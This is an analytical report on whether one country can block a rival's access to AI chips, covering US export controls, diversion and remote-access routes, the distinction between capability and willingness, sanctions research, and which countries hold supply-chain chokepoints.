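# Can one country block a rival's access to AI chips? Capability and willingness in chip embargoes

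## What is an AI chip embargo, and what does it try to stop?

A chip embargo is a set of export controls meant to keep a country from getting AI chips or the means to make them. An export control is a rule that forbids a sale or transfer abroad unless the government grants a licence. The main example began on 7 October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of the chips most useful for AI and the advanced equipment used to make them. American officials intended to cut off China's access to the chips used in its military modernisation and surveillance systems (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025). Washington has revised the rules several times since, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them, and Chinese companies still train large AI models. People therefore disagree about whether the embargo works and what would count as success.

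An AI chip is a processor built to train and run large AI models, and sold mostly for use in data centres. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed to draw images on a screen. Training a model consists largely of multiplying huge tables of numbers. Most of those multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them one at a time. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes data-centre chips from gaming GPUs by their massive parallel processing, fast memory and specialised AI circuits. The distinction is less clear in practice, because gaming chips keep getting more powerful and some buyers use them for AI.

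Compute is the amount of calculation available to an AI developer, set by the number and speed of its chips. Developers need many chips to train the largest models. In 2023 a US executive order asked companies to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Thirty thousand such chips would need 39 days at full speed, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. After training, every answer the model gives a user takes more calculation, called inference. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judge in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already takes up most AI compute.

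According to the same paper, governments restrict chips rather than data, algorithms or trained models because anyone can copy those at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object that officials can count, and whoever holds it keeps everyone else from using it. But chips are also general-purpose hardware, and AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that a company has no control over what customers do with them after the sale. An embargo therefore acts mainly at the moment of sale.

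### From a design to a data centre

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design a chip with specialised software that lays out billions of transistors and tests the circuit before anyone makes it. The company sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon. Lithography machines print each layer's pattern with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Other machines deposit material, etch it away and look for defects. Memory makers meanwhile produce high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging joins the processor and memory into a single unit. A server builder such as Super Micro or Dell mounts several of these units in a machine with power supplies and network connections. Finally, a data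 centre operator installs and cools thousands of servers and links them closely enough to work on one model together.

Some of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that few suppliers can perform them and a replacement takes years to build. The usual example is EUV lithography, which Sastry and colleagues note took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government that wants to stop a rival can in principle intervene at any chokepoint it has power over, and much of the dispute over embargoes is about which governments have power over which chokepoints.

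### How a licence works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls. It sets performance thresholds, and a company that wants to export a chip above them to a restricted country must apply for a licence. The application describes the chip, the buyer and the intended use. Officials then review it under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse the licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its merits.

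BIS changed the policy for one class of chips in January 2026, and the rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), makes a good specimen. It moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China. A chip qualifies if it falls below two limits. Its "total processing performance", a score that combines operations per second with the precision of the numbers, must stay under 21,000, and its memory must move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that:

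- American customers will not wait longer for the product because of the sale;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.

The presumption of denial still applies to an H200 shipped to China from a third country or bought by a Chinese company's branch abroad. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A presumption of denial therefore works partly by discouraging companies from applying.

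Thresholds concern the product. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence.

The October 2022 rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated a year later, covered both finished chips and the machines that make chips. These two kinds of control differ mainly in when they take effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years, whereas a chip factory can go on producing for many. Withholding chips therefore limits the compute a country has now, while withholding machines limits its ability to make up the loss later. For that reason, *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends machine controls to keep chipmaking from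 spreading to more states. According to observers cited in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the American machine controls have caused equipment shortages at Chinese chipmakers and held down their yields, the share of chips that come out usable.

If a government withheld only chips, its rival would have a strong reason to build chip factories and could still buy the equipment for them. Withholding only the equipment would not stop the rival from importing all the chips it wanted.

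### Four routes to compute

A country under embargo can still get compute by licensed purchase, diversion, remote access or domestic production.

**Licensed purchase** is the legal route, and the government that grants the licences decides how much to allow. Chips bought this way are not leaks, though people who count the chips in a rival's data centres sometimes treat them as leaks.

**Diversion** is the movement of legally sold chips to a forbidden user, usually through a third country. The way chips are sold makes diversion easier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a trade in which some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders, and others from small resellers around the world, which get their chips from a few large distributors. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they have "knowledge"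 of a planned diversion, although the law does not let them ignore warning signs.

Recent American prosecutions show how chips are allegedly smuggled, though the charges are unproven. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, describes the case against Earthmade Computer, a California server business whose owner had been arrested by 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers, some containing gaming GPUs, went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork. In another 2026 case, summarised by Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege that men affiliated with Super Micro filled a facility with dummy servers bearing copied serial-number stickers to hide from inspectors that the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

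**Remote access** means renting chips in a foreign data centre instead of importing them, so a ban on shipping chips to a country does not cover it. Data centres in South-East Asia have rented more and more capacity to Chinese customers since 2022, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department responded with an interim rule to curb these rentals. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

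Controls on chipmaking machines are supposed to limit a rival's domestic production. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) rates the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, as only marginally weaker than Nvidia's H200 in computation and memory, but puts Chinese production capacity at a small fraction of Nvidia's. By this assessment, China's problem is more the number of chips it can make than the quality of each one, at least when the comparison is with the H200, which is not Nvidia's newest chip.

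Restricting one route pushes buyers towards the others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) generally favours controls but concedes that they encourage smuggling, domestic supply chains and research into methods that need less compute. A licence system is poorly suited to detecting this shift. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that such a system assumes someone can verify who uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion and prevent equivalent access through the cloud, but the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

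### Denying, delaying and raising the price

Whether an embargo has failed depends on its goal. It may aim to deny the rival a capability, so that the rival never gets enough compute to do some particular thing, such as train a model of a given size. It may aim only to delay the rival from gaining that capability. Or it may aim to make the rival spend more money or effort to gain it, leaving less for everything else.

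Writers switch between these aims, often without noticing. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) describes the American controls as an attempt to "deny" China computing power, and a paragraph later judges them by whether they can "substantially slow" its progress. Sastry and colleagues likewise describe governments that slow their adversaries by denying them the most advanced compute. Yet one large shipment of smuggled chips could defeat a policy of denial while barely affecting a policy of delay.

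A rough calculation relates the three. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI models has doubled about every six months. If two countries both grow at that pace, the one that is behind trails by six months for every halving of its compute relative to the leader:

lag = 6 months × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

A country with a quarter of its rival's compute is a year behind, and a country with a tenth is about 20 months behind. If an embargo only raises the price of a chip by 50 per cent, a developer with a fixed budget can buy two-thirds as many, which puts it three and a half months behind. The formula ignores better algorithms, which could shorten the lag, and assumes that the follower can keep growing. Still, it suggests that a higher price alone does little to hold back a buyer who can find more money. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese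 AI company DeepSeek, said in an interview quoted by City Journal that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on chip shipments.

Permanent denial looks like the hardest of the three to achieve. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* accepts that export controls make compute harder and more expensive to get in the short term, but finds little current or historical evidence that the resulting gap lasts. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that even extensive attacks to destroy a rival's chips would delay it by only a handful of years. This estimate comes from one author's model, and nobody has tried such attacks. If it is right, though, export controls are unlikely to cause a longer delay, since they are a much less drastic step.

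### The two claims

One common claim is that a single country can block a rival by itself. The newsletter ChinaTalk comes close to this claim in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, which calls effective export controls "relatively straightforward" for the United States: write the regulations, then enforce them with billion-dollar fines. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* attributes a similar idea, "chokepoint theory", to the policy's designers. According to this theory, export restrictions could fully cut Chinese companies off from advanced chips and the equipment to make them. But both versions rely on allies. ChinaTalk includes American leverage over treaty partners in its argument, and the chokepoint theory includes companies in the United States "or allied countries". A stricter claim worth testing is that one government could do it whether or not its allies agreed.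 Park denies this outright, because allied companies make memory chips and chipmaking machines that advanced AI needs.

The other claim is that any sufficiently motivated country could undermine a rival's chip supply, so leaks in an embargo show a lack of will, not power. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, an analyst named Sanders defends the part about leaks in the case of the United States. He argues that Washington could reduce smuggling to negligible levels with technology that reports a chip's location, and "only requires the political will to do so". The enforcing agency's limited resources give his argument some support. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* counted fewer than 600 employees at the agency, BIS, to cover all controlled American goods, not only chips.

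None of that carries over to "any" country. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* extends the logic of sabotaging a rival's AI projects to any pair of rivals, and suggests that Russia may have more reason to try it than China because it has less hope of competing. But a country with a reason to attack a rival's chip supply may not have the means to do so. "Undermine" is also a weaker word than "block". A country that wrecked a factory the whole world depended on would undermine its own supply as well as its rival's.

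Smuggled chips could turn up in a Chinese data centre because the United States was unable to stop them whatever it did, or because it could have stopped them but was unwilling to do what that required. Finding them there therefore doesn't show whether the United States is able to block China's access.

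## What separates being able to block chips from being willing to?

Capability is the share of a rival's chip supply that a government could stop if it accepted any losses. Willingness is the level of losses it actually accepts. Both affect how many chips get through an embargo, so explaining why chips get through requires estimating each separately.

In their influential *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that international networks for moving money, goods and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already has. A government can use a hub against an adversary if it has both legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions, such as laws and regulators, that let it direct what the hub does. It can then watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect")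 or cut the adversary off (the "chokepoint effect").

Their two cases show why jurisdiction alone isn't enough. Nearly all major banks send payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels. If the United States and its allies agree, they can make SWIFT exclude a country. Much of the internet depends on American companies and infrastructure. Washington can make those companies hand over information, which lets it spy on the network, but it has no domestic institution through which to demand that they shut another country out.

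Farrell and Newman didn't study chips in detail, although they mention that similar things seem to happen in supply chains. Their framework also deals more with capability than with willingness. A government that controls a hub may still decide not to use it because the drawbacks are too great.

### The price of closing a route

A government can try to close each of the four routes to compute, but every attempt has drawbacks. If it refuses licences, its own companies lose sales. To catch diverted chips, it needs inspectors and investigators, and honest exporters face more paperwork. Limits on remote access annoy the countries that host the data centres. To hold back the rival's own chip production, it has to withhold chipmaking machines, which means asking allied suppliers to give up customers. The rival may retaliate against any of these steps.

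A government closes a route when the value it puts on the chips denied exceeds the price:

value per chip × chips denied > lost sales + enforcement + strain on alliances + retaliation

Governments sometimes restrict chip technology less than they could. The Biden administration gave the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to send restricted technology, below the most advanced level, to their own factories in China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* interprets the waivers as a decision to put the unity of the coalition ahead of the embargo's effectiveness.

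A hypothetical example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose that a rival wants a million chips a year, and that the government trying to stop it, the sender, faces these limits:

| Route | Chips wanted | Share the sender could stop | Chips it could stop | Chips it could not stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchase | 400,000 | 100% | 400,000 | 0 |
| Diversion | 150,000 | 60% | 90,000 | 60,000 |
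| Remote access | 250,000 | 90% | 225,000 | 25,000 |
| Domestic production | 200,000 | 25% | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 76.5% | 765,000 | 235,000 |

The sender could block 765,000 of the 1 million chips, or 76.5 per cent. If it stops only 30 per cent of diversion and leaves every other route open, it blocks 45,000. The other 720,000 that it could have blocked get through because of limited willingness. The remaining 235,000 get through because of limited capability, since the sender could not stop them however willing it was.

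A sender might choose to stop so few chips because of the cost. Suppose it costs $5,000 to stop each of the 45,000 diverted chips that are easiest to catch and $20,000 for each of the other 45,000. Stopping a rented chip costs $12,000, a licensed one $15,000 and a domestic one $30,000. A sender that values denying each chip at $10,000 will stop only the 45,000 easy ones. At $13,000 it will also curb rentals, bringing the total to 270,000, and at $16,000 it will also refuse licences, bringing the total to 670,000. Above $30,000 it will stop all 765,000, so greater motivation can't raise the total further.

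These differences affect how long an embargo delays a rival. At the six-month doubling rate, a rival that gets 955,000 of its million chips falls behind by about 12 days, while one that gets only 235,000 falls behind by about a year.

So far the example assumes that buyers give up when a route closes. Suppose instead that the sender refuses all the licences and the buyers of 100,000 of those chips turn to smugglers. The sender can catch at most 60 per cent of diverted chips, so at least 40,000 get through, and the most it can deny falls from 765,000 to 725,000. If it still catches only 30 per cent, 70,000 get through. An estimate of capability that ignores how buyers adapt will be too high, and refusing licences blocks fewer chips if the government neglects smuggling.

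Retaliation is hard to express as a price per chip, because a rival may respond to the policy as a whole. The first serious restriction might trigger all of the retaliation, in which case the next one would add little. A government that compares routes one at a time could miss this.

### What "sufficiently motivated" leaves open

The claim that any sufficiently motivated country could undermine a rival's chip supply can't be disproved unless it sets a limit on what the country must be willing to spend or sacrifice. If a country tries and fails, a defender of the claim can always reply that the country wasn't motivated enough.

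A defender might also say that a more motivated sender would have dealt with the 235,000 chips in the example, perhaps by bombing the rival's factories. This changes the list of permitted tools. That may be reasonable, but the claim is then about war and has to account for war's losses and expense. The period also matters, because withholding machines can stop little of this year's domestic production but perhaps much more of what the rival would have made in five years.

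A claim about willingness becomes testable when it specifies a loss that governments have accepted, and American policy gives some idea of one. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Chinese firms had ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024, including the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first round of controls. Washington still restricted both chips in October 2023. It was evidently willing to let Nvidia lose billions of dollars in sales, though Nvidia may have delivered some of the chips before then.

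In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of American chip-design software and the H20, a later Nvidia chip made to comply with the rules. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly because China agreed to relax its own controls on critical minerals. So the United States accepted lost sales in 2023 but seems to have been unwilling to go without Chinese minerals in 2025. The two decisions involved different administrations and different chips, so they give only a rough range for the losses the United States will accept.

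One better version of the claim is that a government willing to lose several billion dollars a year in sales, but not to accept a long interruption of its mineral supply, can deny a rival half of its chips for three years. Evidence could show that this is false. Most countries would fail such a test immediately because they have no chip sales to give up.

### Three tests

Nobody can observe motivation directly, and officials have reasons to misstate it. A government that doesn't want to accept the consequences of an embargo may prefer to say it can't impose one. Three kinds of evidence help distinguish unwillingness from inability.

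One way to tell whether a government was unable or unwilling to block chips is to check whether it already had the legal authority. If it could have stopped a sale but let it go ahead, a missing law can't be the explanation. Japan, for example, restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023 under a law passed in 1949. For this reason, CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* concludes that a lack of authority cannot fully explain why Japan and the Netherlands were slow to join the American controls. It leaves open whether the cause was weak political will or poor American diplomacy.

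The same analysis lists enforcement capacity separately from authority and willingness. A country may have a suitable law but hardly any inspectors to enforce it. A missing law also doesn't prove that a country can't block chips, because a government that cares enough can often pass one. China, for example, has adopted at least five laws since 2020 to build up its economic weapons, including some modelled on American powers.

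Policy changes provide a second kind of evidence when only the politics has changed. Between April and August 2025, Washington stopped sales of the H20 and then let them resume, although the chip and BIS's power to refuse licences had stayed the same. Washington had shown that it could stop the sales, so allowing them again was a choice. The January 2026 change of policy on the H200 supports the same conclusion. Both reversals concern licensed purchases, the easiest route to close, so they don't show whether Washington could have stopped smugglers.

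For smuggling, the most informative evidence is whether leakage fell once a government used its authority. In the hypothetical example, the sender stops 30 per cent of diverted chips and 105,000 get through. If a serious enforcement campaign cut that number to 60,000, then 45,000 had been getting through for lack of effort. If it stayed at 105,000, the sender did not have the capability it was thought to have.

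In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis that found Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea. Japan used its authority to restrict exports, but the law didn't cover the same companies' factories abroad. The United States also left a gap when it banned sales of advanced chips to the Chinese military but let Chinese commercial firms buy them. Direct sales stopped, but shell companies kept buying for the military, so in October 2022 Washington extended the ban to all of China.

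This test has weaknesses too. Smuggling may appear to fall because smugglers hide better or buyers have switched to renting, and it may appear to rise because more inspectors find more cases. The November 2026 American rule on remote access will allow a similar comparison for rentals if someone has good figures from before it took effect.

The tests are easier to apply to an embargo that has ended. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Some leaks were deliberate. Members could ask for exceptions, which numbered in the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s. Under one, the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance. Other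 leaks happened against the members' will. By the early 1980s, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had about a thousand agents assigned to steal foreign technology.

In 1982 the deputy director of the CIA said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant technology the Soviets acquired from the West. Taken at face value, this suggests that tighter licensing would have stopped only a minority of it, but the figure includes information that Soviet agents gathered openly, some of which stricter rules might have kept from them. The CIA also had an interest in stressing the threat from spies.

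### Threats that leave no record

Research on economic sanctions has long dealt with a related problem, which is that looking only at imposed sanctions makes the tool seem weaker than it is. In game-theoretic models, a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has a reason to concede as soon as it hears a credible threat. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (2003) points out that most successes should therefore occur before anyone imposes sanctions. A list of imposed sanctions leaves out these cases and contains mostly stubborn targets. Drezner used this selection effect to challenge the long-held view that sanctions are ineffective, which rested mainly on how seldom imposed sanctions produced the desired result.

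Researchers later built a dataset that includes threats. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) uses it to analyse 625 threats made between 1945 and 2005. In 134 cases the target gave in, wholly or partly, before any sanctions began. Senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the other 491 cases, and the target then conceded in 93 of them. That makes 227 concessions, 59 per cent of which came before sanctions, so a study of imposed sanctions alone would have missed more than half of the successes.

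This supports Drezner's prediction about where successes occur, but it doesn't show that threats are more likely to work than sanctions. Only 21 per cent of the threats succeeded at the threat stage, compared with 33 per cent of the sanctions that followed. Morgan (2025), in *Sanction threats*, still judges that sanctions are much more useful when threats are counted too.

The reason for the pattern is also uncertain. Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats worked less often when the issue mattered more to the sender, the opposite of what we would expect if senders and targets were anticipating each other's moves. Senders were also somewhat more likely to carry out their threats when a target held out despite facing heavy costs. The theory predicts that they would tend to back down, because only a determined target would hold out. Morgan and Kobayashi suggest that researchers pay less attention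 to bargaining between governments and more to legal enforcement and how companies adjust.

These findings only partly apply to chip embargoes. Sanctions usually aim to change a policy, and *International Economic Sanctions* describes the logic as imposing costs until the policy is no longer worth keeping. An embargo meant to deny chips may come with no demand, which leaves the rival nothing to concede. Morgan and Kobayashi's dataset excludes such restrictions. When Washington traded access to the H20 chip for minerals, it was using its controls much more like ordinary sanctions.

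The selection effect does apply to companies and third countries, though. Some firms never apply for a licence, and some resellers may turn down a suspicious order because they fear prosecution. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to some South Korean memory chips and machines, and said it might exempt them if Seoul adopted equivalent rules. A government that complied to gain such an exemption would not appear on a list of American penalties. Court cases and counts of smuggled chips also leave out deals that people avoided out of fear. They can show that an embargo leaks, but the share of would-be purchases it stops remains hard to estimate.

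### How capability and willingness affect each other

The hypothetical example treats capability and willingness as separate numbers. In practice each changes the other.

A government is more willing to use a power when it has little to lose by doing so. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10 per cent of the CoCom members' trade, yet they still quarrelled over restricting it. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so they have far more to lose from comparable controls. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that governments also consider future disputes, and are more willing to use economic pressure against a target with which they expect frequent conflict. Some writers on sabotage similarly argue that governments able to strike a rival's data centres will become willing to do so.

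Willingness also determines later capability, because laws, trained inspectors and knowledge of the smuggling trade take years to build. Farrell and Newman note that domestic institutions result from internal political battles, and that governments cannot easily remake them when a new threat appears. A government that neglected enforcement five years ago may now want to stop diversion but not know who the resellers are.

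Delay can do lasting damage even when the law is ready. Japan and the Netherlands announced export controls on chipmaking machines in March 2023 but did not start enforcing them until July and September. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose to $5 billion in June and July of that year, from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis cited by CSIS. Most of the equipment came from those two countries. They could still stop later shipments, but they could not take back the machines already in China.

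Expecting an embargo to fail can discourage governments and companies from trying to make it work. In the 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. Toshiba's machines then helped the Soviets make quieter submarine propellers. France defended its own sale partly on the ground that CoCom "did not work very well". Sabatini and Isard (2025) note that difficulties in enforcing sanctions affect both their success and how effective the public thinks they are. If officials promise that an embargo will stop every chip, even a fairly successful one will look like a failure, and its opponents will have an argument for abandoning it.

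Being more willing to block chips can, however, weaken a country's ability to do so. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the infrastructure for international communications, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. *Hard Then, Harder Now* similarly predicts that the longer a government uses a chip chokepoint, the more time its target will have to find a way around it and the more reluctant its partners will become to help.

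## Which countries could stop the supply of AI chips on their own?

The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could each halt most of the world's production of advanced AI chips by withholding something that other countries make far too little of, or don't make at all. Germany probably could too, though it would take longer. China could make production more expensive and perhaps interrupt it. Far fewer countries could keep chips from one rival while everyone else kept buying them.

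An embargo aims at selective denial, which means stopping supply to one country while others keep theirs. This differs from general disruption, which stops supply to everyone.

### Why so many countries have a veto

TSMC can't make AI chips alone. It needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which in turn needs light sources from TRUMPF and optics from Zeiss, both German companies. TSMC also needs Japanese chemicals, and its customers need American design software. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that each of these suppliers is necessary but none is sufficient.

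Engineers would call this a chain in series. Let x₁ be the number of AI chips a year for which the first stage can do its part, x₂ the number for the second stage, and so on. Then

output = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A supplier that alone controls one stage of production can stop all output, whatever the other suppliers do. But it can't raise output above the capacity of the most limited other stage, so it can't guarantee anyone a supply. Suppose a country depends on ten such suppliers, each with a 95 per cent chance of delivering in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten deliver is only about 60 per cent.

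Chip production can involve more than a thousand steps and 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). That doesn't create a thousand vetoes, because several companies can often do the same step. If one of them refuses to sell, the damage depends on how much the others can add:

fall in supply = share withheld − spare capacity of the other suppliers

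A country with 40 per cent of a market cannot stop supply on its own if its competitors have enough idle factories to replace its output, while a country with 15 per cent can cause a shortage if they have none. Stocks also delay the effect of a cutoff, so a factory that has six months of material and needs nine months to find a new supplier loses three months of production.

Unusually many steps in the AI chip supply chain have hardly any alternative suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts only one to three companies at many steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the international control list for nuclear exports.

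Losing a major supplier doesn't always stop production. In 2014, fighting in Ukraine disrupted the supply of purified neon, which is used in lithography and came mostly from a few Ukrainian firms. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) reports that the price rose by 600 per cent and that analysts expected new capacity to take years. Chipmakers paid the higher price and recycled as much neon as they could.

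### What each country controls

American companies design most AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* attributes the vast majority to Nvidia. Most of the nearest substitutes are also American: AMD's chips and those that Google, Amazon and Microsoft design for their own data centres. The Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba also design AI chips.

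The United States also had 96 per cent of the market for chip-design software around 2021, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. Losing that software would hinder new designs, but factories could keep making chips that had already been designed. Lin adds that software is easier to transfer than machinery, which makes this chokepoint harder to hold for long.

American machines may be harder to replace. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculates that in 2024 American companies had 61 per cent of the market for machines that deposit thin films on wafers and 59 per cent of the market for dry-etching machines, which carve the finest patterns. In five years Chinese companies had raised their share of the deposition market from 2 to 7 per cent. They still had less than 1 per cent of the market for machines that deposit material one layer of atoms at a time, which the most advanced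 chips require. These figures count only sales, so they exclude any tools that a Chinese conglomerate builds for its own use.

The Netherlands has the clearest monopoly. ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, and Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China won't have a working one of its own before 2030. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, attributes the delay more to ASML's supply chain and three decades of data from factories using its equipment than to the difficulty of copying a machine. Older deep ultraviolet machines are the nearest substitute, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC reportedly used them to make fairly advanced chips. But ASML dominates that market too. Around 2021 it made 91 per cent of the most capable type, and Japan's Nikon made the rest.

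A Dutch cut-off would stop TSMC from expanding well before it stopped TSMC from producing, because the machines already in its factories would keep working for as long as it could maintain them. Germany's veto would take longer still to affect output, because ASML would first have to run out of Zeiss optics for new machines before chip factories ran short of machines. A company trying to replace ASML would also have to replace Zeiss, so building a new lithography industry wouldn't be a quick solution.

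Taiwan could stop the supply much faster. The most advanced chips come mainly from its factories, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain*. Taiwan's lead doesn't show in figures for the whole industry, which include the simple chips in cars and household appliances. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) gives Taiwan 18 per cent of all wafer fabrication and China 24 per cent. For packaging and testing, the figures are 28 per cent for Taiwan and 30 per cent for China.

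Samsung and Intel are the nearest substitutes for TSMC, and all three are building factories in the United States. Moving production to them would be slow. The OECD's *The chip landscape* finds limited scope for one factory to take over another's work, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of factories needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. If production in Taiwan halted, data centres could keep using their existing chips, so total compute would stop growing at first and fall only as old chips failed.

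South Korea's chokepoint is high-bandwidth memory. Kim (2026), in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*, puts the American company Micron's market share in the mid-teens in per cent, which leaves roughly 85 per cent for Samsung and SK Hynix if other makers are negligible. Micron aimed to raise its share into the twenties by the end of 2026. If South Korea stopped selling and Micron raised its output by a third, the world would have only about a fifth of its previous supply of this memory.

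Micron lacks the factories to produce much more soon. It has brought forward the first shipments from a new plant in Taiwan, but only to the middle of 2027. Chinese memory makers are growing quickly, though mainly in ordinary memory. In the third quarter of 2026, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) had 9 per cent of the market for all DRAM, which includes high-bandwidth memory, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). The market researchers behind that figure thought CXMT's share might fall as Korean firms began supplying the newest high-bandwidth memory.

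Stocks of DRAM wouldn't help for long. ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 3분기 연속 D램 점유율 1위 수성* (2025) reported in November 2025 that suppliers' stocks were almost gone. In June 2026, Micron's chief executive expected shortages to last beyond 2027.

Japan has several chokepoints. The Japan Times (2019) reported that three Japanese companies controlled about 90 per cent of the market for EUV photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that takes the circuit pattern. Around 2021, two others made 96 per cent of the machines that apply photoresist to wafers. The American firm DuPont is one possible alternative supplier of EUV photoresist. In *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*, Ma (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers have claimed "significant progress" towards making photoresist at home. However, the article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, and the claim doesn't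 establish that they can supply the EUV kind in volume. Factories use up photoresist continuously, so a cut-off would stop them as soon as their stocks ran out, whereas a ban on new machines could take years to do so.

China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces most of its gallium and much of its germanium. These materials matter more to the equipment around an AI processor than to the processor itself. Gallium goes mainly into radio, power and optical components, and rare earths into magnets and polishing compounds. Other countries have the ores and could refine them, but building up that capacity would probably take years. Buyers can also recycle and stockpile, and chipmakers need fairly small amounts. The neon shortage suggests that a Chinese cut-off would raise costs sharply before it stopped production, though a long ban on several materials at once would be harder to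 withstand.

### Who could single out a rival

A country's ability to single out a rival depends largely on whether its companies sell to that rival directly. ASML can refuse to sell a machine to a Chinese factory and still supply TSMC, but that doesn't stop Nvidia from selling China chips that TSMC made with ASML's machines. The Netherlands could prevent those sales by cutting off TSMC, but then nobody would get the chips. Otherwise it would have to persuade or compel TSMC or Nvidia to refuse Chinese customers.

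The table applies this reasoning to each country. The rival is China in every row except the last, where it is the United States.

| Country | If it refused everyone | If it refused only the rival | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most AI chip sales would stop at once | China would lose direct access to the best finished chips | Its chip companies' sales; with a general halt, its own AI industry's supply |
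| Netherlands | Chip factories could not expand, and would later decline | Chinese factories would lose new machines, but China could still import chips | ASML's sales, and its own chip imports in a general halt |
| Germany | ASML would run out of parts for new machines | Chinese machine builders would lose German optics | Sales to ASML, its companies' main route into lithography |
| Taiwan | Most advanced production would stop at once | Chinese designers would lose their best manufacturer, but could still buy foreign designs | Its most important industry |
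| South Korea | New AI chips would soon lack memory | Chinese designers would lose the leading memory suppliers | Sales in an industry that earns a large share of its exports |
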